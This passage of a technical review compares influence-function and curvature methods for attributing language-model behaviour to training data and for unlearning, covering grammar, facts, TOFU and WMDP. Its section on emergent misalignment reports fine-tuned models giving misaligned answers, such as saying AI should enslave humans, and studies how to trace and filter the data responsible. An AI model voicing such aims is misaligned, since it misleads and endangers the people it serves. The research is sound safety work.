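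| Construction | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | similar to K-FAC |

K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on every construction. According to the paper's text, GradSim was consistently the weakest, but TrackStar did much worse on wh-islands. Each model was trained with only one random seed, and with 33 pairs, the gaps for negative polarity items could easily be due to chance. The wh-island filter was also unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences it selected contained the construction.

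Facts were harder to attribute. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. This lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, leaving 52 usable facts for the main corpus and 261 for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best and K-FAC was close behind, but no influence method exceeded 35% on the main corpus or 26% on Wikipedia.

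The amount of training data also mattered. In the next table, the first number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the construction was removed. The second is the percentage of K-FAC's top ten that contained the construction, calculated from counts in the paper's appendix. These percentages cover every test pair, so they differ from those above.

| Construction | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
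|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | +3.6 / 73 | −2.7 / 74 | −44.2 / 50 | −25.1 / 44 |
| Negative polarity items | −16.0 / 23 | −15.0 / 22 | −27.0 / 33 | −32.0 / 31 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | −23.2 / 67 | −9.6 / 76 | −4.7 / 76 | −6.8 / 77 |
| Wh-islands | −9.2 / 32 | −2.5 / 41 | −11.5 / 43 | −14.2 / 42 |

The reflexives row shows that a ranking can look relevant and still be weak evidence of cause. At 68 million tokens, removing every reflexive the filter found did not hurt the model, yet 73% of K-FAC's top sentences contained one. Nearly all of those had the same pronoun as the test sentence. K-FAC was probably matching words, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding for their smallest model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports the same tendency in small models using a method that does not invert a matrix, so a better curvature approximation may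 not remove it.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can learn a construction from a sentence that doesn't contain it. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the sentences without the construction were related to it in similar ways. They also cite William Dai and colleagues (2026), who found that removing influential sentences the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Some of the apparent mistakes in the ranking are therefore probably real influences.

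### How compression and normalisation affect the comparison

Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to a 64 by 64 grid, about a thousandth of the original size for the largest matrices in the bigger model. K-FAC measures curvature before this compression, while TrackStar measures it afterwards, when sharp and flat directions are already mixed together. K-FAC also draws labels from the model, whereas TrackStar uses the empirical Fisher. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects more than the structure of their curvature matrices. Comparing K-FAC with GradSim is cleaner because they use the same compression and normalisation and differ only in whether they use curvature.

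TrackStar's uneven results may come from its use of the queries' gradients to downplay what the queries have in common. This helps when the queries are about different facts, because they share little except the way the questions are worded. But queries that all test wh-islands have the wh-island itself in common, so the same step could suppress what the search is meant to find. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

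Normalisation makes GradSim a stronger baseline than the dot product used in earlier studies, so K-FAC's lead over it is more convincing. But a normalised score measures only how well the direction of a sentence's gradient matches the query's, and no longer estimates how much the output would change if the sentence were removed. Normalisation also favours very short texts, in which one name can make up most of the gradient. Of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for Wikipedia facts, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

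### Attribution compared with text search

BM25 needs no gradients and no access to the model, so an influence method should offer something that BM25 can't. BM25 was perfect on reflexives because finding them only requires matching a word. It did badly on facts partly because the scoring method subtracts the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France", which cancels out "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, BM25 improved substantially.

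Chang and colleagues found a clearer difference between text search and influence scores when they searched all 365 million passages of their model's training data. BM25, a text search method, returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, which uses gradients. But one training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. This second test favours gradient methods, because comparing gradients approximates the effect of one small training step. It also doesn't show what would happen if the passage had never been in the training data. Even so, text search is better for finding where a fact is stated, and influence scores for finding text that changes the model's predictions.

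### The layers that studies leave out

Many studies, including *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), follow Grosse and colleagues in fitting the curvature only on feed-forward layers. This leaves out the attention weights, which make up a third of the weights in a standard GPT-2 layer.

The two-weight example used throughout shows how much influence a score can miss when it uses only feed-forward layers or treats layers as separate blocks. Suppose the first weight is in a feed-forward layer and the second is in an attention layer, and both the query and the training example have the gradient (1, −1). The true influence is 20. Using the feed-forward weight alone gives 1. Adding the attention weight as a separate block gives only 2, because it still ignores the interaction between the two weights. If both gradients are instead (0, 1), the feed-forward score is zero, although the true influence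 is about 5.3.

Attention layers compare tokens by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, the query and key projections, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore extends EK-FAC to treat the two projections jointly.

It's not clear how much these omissions change real rankings. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that attention layers alone worked about as well as feed-forward layers and used much less memory. It also found that keeping only every fifth or sixth layer usually gave scores that correlated above 0.9 with the originals, though the correlation fell to 0.6–0.7 on medical and mathematical data. This suggests that the layers carry much of the same information, at least for the fine-tuned models in that study. Sindlinger and colleagues covered both kinds of layer but did not measure the effect of leaving out attention.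 Until someone measures this with retrained models, a low score from a feed-forward-only study is weak evidence that a passage had no influence.

### When richer curvature was worth its cost

K-FAC was worth the extra computation for grammar. Fitting it took one pass over the training data, and on average 54% of its top ten sentences were relevant, compared with 40% for GradSim, which uses no curvature. TrackStar also needed a pass to fit its matrix, but averaged only 40%. For facts, K-FAC had no advantage over TrackStar.

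In these tests, the eigenvalue correction improved scores too little to justify the extra pass over the data that EK-FAC needs. In a smaller comparison on the same grammar tasks, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC averaged 55.9%. With a tenth of the damping, the averages were 55.4% and 55.0%. The main experiments used a faster version of K-FAC that combines the curvature correction with the compression. This lowered scores by about 2 points, several times the gain from the eigenvalue correction.

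In small networks, by contrast, the same correction recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost to K-FAC. Damping may explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues used none, while Sindlinger and colleagues set it in proportion to the average eigenvalue, which hides errors in much smaller eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues also used single sentences, averaging 39 tokens in the main corpus, so correlations between tokens could distort K-FAC's eigenvalues less than in the 512-token passages that Grosse and colleagues used. The correction could still be worthwhile for long documents or light damping, and a small sample would be enough to check whether it changes the ranking.

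## Tracing misaligned behaviour to training data

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it misbehave on many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Training on faulty advice about medicine, careers or car maintenance also causes emergent misalignment.

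Developers want to know which training examples cause misaligned behaviour so that they can remove them. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to filter the data and retrain, which is a more direct test of influence scores than is usual for language models.

### Ranking examples of bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned language models on three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. They trained with LoRA for a single pass through 5,900 examples from each dataset, mostly using OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and had a second model score every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were rare before fine-tuning but made up about 45% of answers after training on the career advice.

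To compute influence, they needed a gradient that represents misalignment in general. They built one from the sampled answers:

query gradient = Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)∇log p(answer j)

Here sⱼ is an answer's score and s̄ is the average score of answers to the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers enter with opposite signs, so features they share, such as being written in English, largely cancel out.

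Paulo and colleagues scored the training examples with EK-FAC and, separately, with the cosine similarity between gradients, which involves no curvature. They do not report the damping constant for EK-FAC. As a baseline they used WildGuard, a classifier that judges from the text alone whether a reply is harmful.

For each filter they retrained 12 models, combining four initialisations with three data orders. The table shows approximate results for career advice.

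| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | 47% |

Paulo and colleagues also trained separate models on each tenth of the data, ranked by predicted influence. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, including in the middle of the ranking. The top tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less.

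The most influential examples were often blatantly wrong, such as telling a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Some of the least influential were merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But another model's ratings of the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence predicted the retraining results less well than EK-FAC did.

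Training on even the least influential 5% of the data made about 20% of answers misaligned. Some of the difference between groups came from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80% of the time, down from 95%.

### Whether the models really differ

Paulo and colleagues also computed scores for Qwen and Llama models of several sizes and found that the most influential examples differed between models. Noise in the curvature estimate cannot explain this, because they used gradient cosine similarity for the comparison, which does not involve curvature.

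Other kinds of noise could still contribute to the disagreement between models. On the car advice dataset, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. If all models shared one true ranking and their scores were equally noisy, the correlation between models should also be around 0.8. Random variation between runs therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

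Comparing seeds does not reveal errors that recur in every run of a model. Suppose a training example affects two models equally, but acts through a flat direction in one and a sharp direction in the other. Leaving out curvature would underrate the example in the first model, whatever the seed, so the example would seem to affect the models differently. Leaving out curvature avoids noise in estimating it but can introduce this kind of bias.

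The retraining results are better evidence of a real difference between the models. For OLMo, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, filtering a model's data generally worked better with its own scores than with scores from other models. If examples had the same effects in every model, the most accurate set of scores should have worked best for all three. This suggests that different groups of examples matter for different models.

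The size of these differences may depend on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, but every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on the bad advice. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer evaluation prompts substantially change the measured rate. Comparing filters on the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't show that the differences would be as large on other questions.

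### From groups to single examples

Retraining without a fifth of the data measures the combined effect of the removed examples, so it cannot show that any one of them caused the behaviour. Removing the most influential fifth of the career dataset (1,180 examples) lowered misalignment by about 5 percentage points, an average of 0.004 points per example. Noise between runs would hide an effect that small, as it would when removing a single image from a large dataset. An unusually influential example would be easier to detect, but the experiment did not test any example alone.

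A ranking of training examples can be accurate enough for filtering groups and still be wrong about many individual examples. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software library that Paulo and colleagues used. To test the library, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.26, while MAGIC, a form of unrolled differentiation, reached 0.98.

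If the effects of examples add up, an LDS of 0.26 means the scores correlate at roughly 0.26 with the true effects of single examples. If both also follow a bell curve, the top fifth of examples by score would have an average true effect about 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, so removing them should help. But about 35% of those examples would have a below-average effect. The scores may not be equally accurate on bad advice and Wikipedia text, but the same reasoning applies to any imperfect ranking. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods like MAGIC when the precise order of examples matters.

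The assumption that examples' effects add up is doubtful here. Training OLMo on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, which would be strange if every example contributed a fixed amount. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also argues that the effect of harmful examples depends on the structure of the dataset and on how difficult the task is for the model. An example's influence may therefore depend on the rest of the training set, so any claim that an example caused the behaviour needs to specify what else the model was trained on.

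### Attributing data to an internal direction

*Concept Influence* changes what the score measures. The usual score targets a chosen output, so it can favour examples that share incidental words or topics with that output. Concept Influence instead estimates how an example affects the model's activations along a direction v that represents a trait such as "evil":

influence = ∇f_vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), with f_v = v·a(x)

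Here a(x) is the activation at one layer for a query x. Only the first gradient differs from the ordinary formula.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides independent evidence that such directions matter. It identified a small set of directions in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model caused misalignment.

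*Concept Influence* tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. After fine-tuning, the researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. Another model then rated the retrained models for evil and sycophancy.

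The two methods that use curvature relied on EK-FAC with λ = 0.001. The researchers compared them with two simpler methods, which they derived from the version without curvature. Ignoring how activations depend on the weights reduces that version to v·∇ₐL(z), the slope of the training loss along the concept direction. Projection Difference approximates this slope by comparing activations on the training reply y with those on the model's own reply y′:

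score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Vector Filter drops the second term, so the model does not have to generate any replies. Its score is simply v·a(x, y).

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Results after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 1,161 seconds | Worse than Concept Influence on every fine-tuning dataset |
| Concept Influence with EK-FAC | 1,170 seconds | Best at changing evil in Qwen on all four datasets |
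| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | Better than influence functions for evil on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on maths |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | Competitive on opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on maths |

The times for the first two methods do not include computing the inverse curvature, so the real difference in speed is larger.

The simpler methods worked best when the bad data resembled the behaviour under test. A biased political opinion may activate an "evil" direction directly, while a wrong answer to a sum probably does not, even if training on it changes the model. Gradient methods can detect this effect because they estimate how training on an example would change the weights.

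In a test on real data, Vector Filter did best, though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on a public set of human-written conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also reports success without curvature. It used a direction in the activations to find the preference data that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests. Removing that data and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

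Such retraining is usually impractical for pre-training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks web documents by how strongly they activate features linked to misalignment. The models' pre-training data was not public, so the search used a substitute collection, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on a given document. A high rank therefore shows that a document strongly activates the features, but not that the models learned them from it.

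### Weighting examples for steering

Influence scores can also select data for changing a model without retraining it. Activation steering shifts a model's activations towards or away from a concept while the model runs. Standard methods weight all examples equally when learning the shift. *Steering by Influence* uses EK-FAC to give more weight to the examples that most express the concept, with separate weights for each layer.

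Influence weights gave the clearest gains when used to suppress toxic text with a steering method that learns the shifts for all layers together. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 34.4% without steering to 9.5% with equal weights and 1.8% with influence weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 26.8%, 10.1% and 5.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was the same with either weighting.

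With a simpler steering method, the influence weights sometimes made results much worse. On Llama, they reduced toxicity from 25.7% to 17.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering Llama to write about objects such as balloons and churches succeeded 2.9% of the time with influence weights, compared with 25.1% with equal weights.

These results do not show whether curvature helped, because *Steering by Influence* compares EK-FAC weights with equal weights but not with weights from a plain gradient comparison. It notes that very heavy damping would reduce EK-FAC to a plain gradient comparison and so isolate the effect of curvature, but it does not report that test. It does report a rank correlation of 0.317 between the EK-FAC ranking and one based on activations. The activation method omits both gradients and curvature, so either omission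 could explain the disagreement.

### Target or curvature

Across these studies, the choice of what to attribute seems to have mattered more than the curvature approximation. In *Concept Influence*, the two EK-FAC methods used the same approximation and differed only in their target. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and the concept direction gave better results after retraining. Paulo and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the scoring method. Their EK-FAC and gradient cosine rankings largely agreed, and EK-FAC was only slightly better for filtering.

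The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and datasets. Cosine similarity also normalises the gradients, which can improve a ranking by itself and may have hidden some of the benefit of curvature. An unsuitable damping constant could also have made EK-FAC look less useful than it is.

The choice of target can also mislead. A direction labelled "evil" may favour examples that look evil to a reader, and those examples can seem convincing even if they had little effect on the model. Retraining can test whether a group of examples had an effect, but a developer who only reads the top of the list doesn't have that check.

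A direct test would score the same data for both targets, with and without EK-FAC, while keeping normalisation fixed and trying several values of λ. *Concept Influence* derives the version without curvature as the first step towards its methods that need less compute, but its retraining experiments skip that version and test the methods that also drop the weight gradients.

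## Unlearning: diagonal against Kronecker-factored curvature

Filtering a small fine-tuning set and retraining is practical, but retraining a large language model from scratch usually isn't. Unlearning instead edits the trained weights to change the model's behaviour on a forget set while preserving it on a retain set. Curvature determines which edits preserve behaviour on the retain set, and many unlearning methods use only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In the most direct comparison so far, unlearning with a diagonal approximation damaged other behaviour much more than unlearning with K-FAC, while K-FAC and EK-FAC gave similar results.

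### Two aims

"Unlearning" can mean imitating a model that never trained on the forget set, or stopping a model from producing a whole class of outputs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the first aim untraining in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. In their example, a classifier learns to recognise shapes from a dataset with many circles and few stars, and the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without the forget set will still recognise the two circles, because it learned from the other circles, but it will probably get the star wrong. Successful untraining should give the same result. If the aim is to remove the concept of a circle, the model should fail on every circle, including those outside the forget set.

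A high error on the forget set can therefore be a sign of failure. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, retrained an image classifier without 100 photographs from one class, and it misclassified only 19.3% of them. An unlearning method that raised this error to 100% would be suppressing correct answers that the retrained model still gives.

### Deriving the Gauss-Newton step

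Let g be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and v a small change to the weights. The change raises the forget loss by about gᵀv. It also moves the model's outputs on the retain set by about ½vᵀGv, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix computed on the retain set. There is no first-order term, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the weights don't change. The best small edit solves

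maximise gᵀv subject to ½vᵀGv ≤ c

where c is the permitted change in the retained outputs. Adding a multiplier μ for the limit and setting the derivative to zero gives g = μGv, so v = G⁻¹g/μ. The limit then determines μ:

v = √(2c) · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

This is the direction influence functions give for removing the whole forget set. The influence formula also determines how far to move, whereas here that distance depends on the chosen value of c.

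The same step can therefore serve both aims. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show that in linear regression a single Newton step with retain-set curvature reproduces retraining exactly, though this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In the ten-number example, removing the number 14 should shift the average by −1, but the influence formula predicted −0.9 because it used the curvature from all ten numbers. The nine remaining numbers supply nine tenths of that curvature, so using only their curvature changes the prediction to −0.9/0.9, or −1.

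### What a wrong matrix does to the step

Suppose the retain-set curvature is the two-weight matrix used throughout, with ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal. The forget loss depends only on the first weight, so g = (1, 0). The limit c is 0.5.

With the full matrix, the step is about (2.29, −2.06). The change in the second weight offsets most of the first's effect on retained behaviour, and the forget loss rises by 2.29. With the diagonal, the step is (1, 0), which reaches the same limit but raises the forget loss by only 1. To raise it by 2.29, the diagonal step would have to change the retained outputs by 2.63, more than five times the limit.

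The diagonal step is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), along the sharp direction, and (0.5, −0.5), along the flat one. The two parts raise the forget loss equally, but the sharp part causes 95% of the change in retained behaviour. A better step would move much further along the flat direction and hardly at all along the sharp one.

An error in the matrix's overall scale matters less, because it changes only the length of the step. Tuning the step size can correct that, but not an error in direction.

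### Unlearning with a diagonal

Golatkar and colleagues ran into this problem early. In their theory, forgetting takes a Newton step followed by random noise, but they found that the diagonal of the Fisher matrix was "not a good enough approximation" for the step. They dropped the step and kept only the noise, adding more to weights with low curvature on the retain set. This method, Fisher forgetting, damaged other behaviour: when they used it to forget the 100 photographs, the error on the remaining training data rose from zero to 8%.

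Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink weights instead of adding noise. They compute each weight's Fisher value on the forget set and on all the training data. If the first is more than a chosen multiple of the second, they multiply the weight by

min(b · F_all/F_forget, 1)

where b controls the strength. With b = 1, a weight with 20 times the Fisher value on the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The method was competitive with approaches that retrain, at least on image classifiers, and 50 to 250 times faster than Fisher forgetting. But it treats each weight separately, so it can't adjust one weight to make up for shrinking another.

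The best-known diagonal method for language models is *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2024). It takes many small steps using *Sophia* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), a training algorithm designed for pre-training. Each step divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the diagonal curvature, then clips the result to limit how far each weight moves.

SOUL clearly improved on the standard AdamW optimizer. Jia and colleagues used both to raise the loss on a forget set of facts about invented authors while lowering the loss on a retain set, an objective known as gradient difference. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 85.25% to 72.75% with AdamW and to 10.25% with SOUL, while accuracy on retained authors was 76.50% with AdamW and 72.25% with SOUL. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from curvature, because SOUL also clips the update to each weight, which can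 override the curvature estimate. Wherever the estimated curvature is small enough for the clipping limit to apply, every weight moves by the same amount.

Off-diagonal Fisher entries can together outweigh the diagonal even when each one is small. In support of the diagonal approximation, *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) cites a finding that off-diagonal entries are usually smaller than diagonal ones by a factor of √n, where n is the number of weights. With a million weights, each off-diagonal entry would be a thousandth of a diagonal one, but each row would have nearly a million of them. If they all had the same sign and all the weights changed by the same amount, their combined effect would be about a thousand times that of the diagonal.

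### How K-FADE works

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, went back to the step that Golatkar and colleagues had dropped and computed it with K-FAC or EK-FAC. Their method, K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), splits the forget set into as many parts as there will be steps. For each part, it does the following:

1. Fit the curvature matrix G̃ on the retain set, using the current weights.
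2. Average the gradients of the forget loss over this part of the forget set to get g.
3. Solve r = (G̃ + λI)⁻¹g, where λ is the damping.
4. Add α·r/√(gᵀr) to the weights, where α is the step size.

Apart from damping, the last line is the formula derived above, with α in place of √(2c). Dividing by √(gᵀr) keeps the estimated change in retained outputs roughly constant from step to step. It also avoids a new search for α when λ changes.

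When the aim is to imitate retraining, K-FADE raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the forget set. When the aim is to suppress outputs, it instead raises log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the forget text. This second loss keeps a strong gradient even when the model is confident. At p = 0.99, lowering the token's raw score by a small amount raises cross-entropy by only a hundredth of that amount, but raises log((1 − p)/p) by the full amount.

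### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests suppression with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It also supplies related documents as forget sets. McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, taking four steps on the biology documents and four on the cybersecurity documents.

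They compared K-FADE with two methods that don't invert a curvature matrix. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget text while keeping them steady on the retain text. ELM trains the model to give harmless but fluent replies. In the table, MMLU measures general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates written replies out of 10. The last column is the average KL divergence per token from the original model's outputs on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

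| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods bring accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their differences on biology and cybersecurity are within the margin of error. K-FADE's output change, in the last column, is 45% below RMU's. K-FADE fitted its curvature without using the instructions, so the limit on output change also held for a different kind of text.

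A low average can hide serious local damage. When asked a school biology question about how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model replied with meaningless fragments. RMU caused similar failures on passages about smallpox and Ebola, and ELM damaged the model's ability to explain simple computer programs.

The retain text may have contributed to K-FADE's failures. For the biology steps, K-FADE measured curvature on 4,000 passages from Wikipedia, few of which are likely to discuss cell biology. Weight changes that ruin harmless biology would then have low measured curvature, just as pruning gives low scores to weights that the model doesn't use on the calibration text. For the cybersecurity steps, McKinney and colleagues added 4,000 harmless passages on that subject.

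These results show that a Gauss-Newton step can work well on a language model, but they don't isolate the effect of curvature, since RMU and ELM also differ from K-FADE in other ways. In preliminary runs on WMDP, McKinney and colleagues found that SOUL lowered MMLU significantly more than the other methods did for the same reduction in biology accuracy.

### Imitating a retrained model

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests the other aim, and the invented authors in the SOUL experiment come from it. Researchers fine-tune one model on questions and answers about all the authors, and a reference model on the same data minus the authors to be forgotten. After unlearning, the first model should match the reference model.

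To compare them, TOFU computes a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. This is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of ratios. The benchmark's forget quality score is the p-value of that test, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference.

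A forget quality of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the model forgot 85% of the data. The p-values also make the gaps between methods look larger than they are. The forget set with 10% of the authors has 400 questions, and at that sample size a p-value of 0.85 corresponds to a largest gap of about 4 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value of 0.02 corresponds to about 11 points, and 5.6×10⁻¹⁴ to about 28.

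The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B on that forget set. K-FADE here uses K-FAC and takes a single step. SimNPO is a strong method that uses no curvature. Model utility combines nine measures of performance on other questions, and the last column shows how closely answers about the retained authors match the correct text. For each method, McKinney and colleagues reported the run with the highest product of forget quality and utility.

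| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.021 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| SOUL | 5.6×10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE comes closest to the retrained model on forget quality, and its utility is nearly as high as SOUL's. But its score on the retained authors is only 0.52, against 0.98 for the retrained model, so the step erased much of what it was supposed to protect. The combined utility score largely hides this loss. The loss is larger than one would expect from a step that minimises changes to the retain set, which suggests that the curvature approximation, the quadratic approximation or both were still poor at this step size.

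On the smaller forget set, which contains 5% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO 0.63. Neither score indicates a detectable difference from the retrained model, so K-FADE's higher score is little evidence that it unlearned better.

### Why the SOUL comparison is weak evidence

Most of the gap between 0.85 and 5.6×10⁻¹⁴ could have causes other than SOUL's diagonal curvature. SOUL takes many clipped steps with momentum, while K-FADE takes one step, and the two methods use different objectives.

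Gradient difference gives the forget set a negative weight in the loss, while retraining gives it a weight of zero, so the two methods lead to different models. In the ten-number example, changing the weight of 14 from 1 to −1 moves the best answer from 5 to 2.75, past the retrained answer of 4. Perfect curvature would only help the algorithm reach 2.75 faster.

Jia and colleagues also measured success differently. Their forget quality is one minus the p-value of a test comparing answers on the forget set with answers on the retain set. It rewards a model for treating the two sets as differently as possible, and SOUL scored a perfect 1.00. McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL with its default settings and scored it against the retrained model, which penalises unlearning too much. When asked for a forgotten author's name, the SOUL model replied with a jumble of Cyrillic characters, while the retrained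 model gave a plausible wrong name.

In a related experiment on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues stopped several unlearning methods when the forget loss matched that of a retrained network, and the outputs still differed greatly between methods. A result on one measure of forgetting is weak evidence about the others, so a fair test of curvature approximations has to keep the objective and the measure fixed.

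### Changing only the curvature matrix

McKinney and colleagues compared the identity matrix, a diagonal matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC on Phi-1.5, a small language model fine-tuned on TOFU. They used each matrix to compute a single K-FADE step to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. For each, they tried a range of step sizes and compared forget quality with the change in outputs on the retain set.

K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly, and both did much better than the diagonal. The diagonal also reached high forget quality, but only with steps large enough to significantly damage the model's utility and change its outputs on the retain set, as expected from the two-weight example.

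Trying a range of step sizes rules out an error of scale, so the diagonal approximation must do worse because of the direction of its step. All the versions also share the same objective and take a single step, so momentum, clipping and overshooting towards a different target can't explain the gap.

Damping is the main weakness of the comparison. The diagonal, the identity and EK-FAC used λ = 10⁻¹⁰, while K-FAC used 10⁻⁸. The diagonal and EK-FAC can still be compared because they share the same λ, but a λ that suits one matrix may not suit another. With so little damping, a weight with almost no measured curvature can get an enormous multiplier. *AIM* (2026), a recent unlearning method that also uses a diagonal, sets the damping to the average of the diagonal entries, so no weight's multiplier can be more than twice that of a weight with average curvature.

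A diagonal with heavier damping might therefore have done better. With a large enough λ, the diagonal becomes the identity, so the ablation covers both ends of the range of damping but not the values in between, where the best diagonal may lie. The result also comes from one small model and one forget set.

K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly, which is consistent with the grammar experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues. On TOFU, fitting EK-FAC to the whole retain set took about as long as retraining the model, which unlearning is largely meant to avoid. Using K-FAC or fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples was faster and lost little quality. McKinney and colleagues still preferred full EK-FAC when quality mattered most.

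The curvature matrix may matter less when an algorithm takes many steps. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared diagonal training algorithms with ones that use the matrix structure of each layer. During unlearning on a model with a billion weights, the diagonal estimates had almost no similarity to the true covariance of the gradients. The estimate from SOAP, which works in a Kronecker eigenbasis much as EK-FAC does, came closest.

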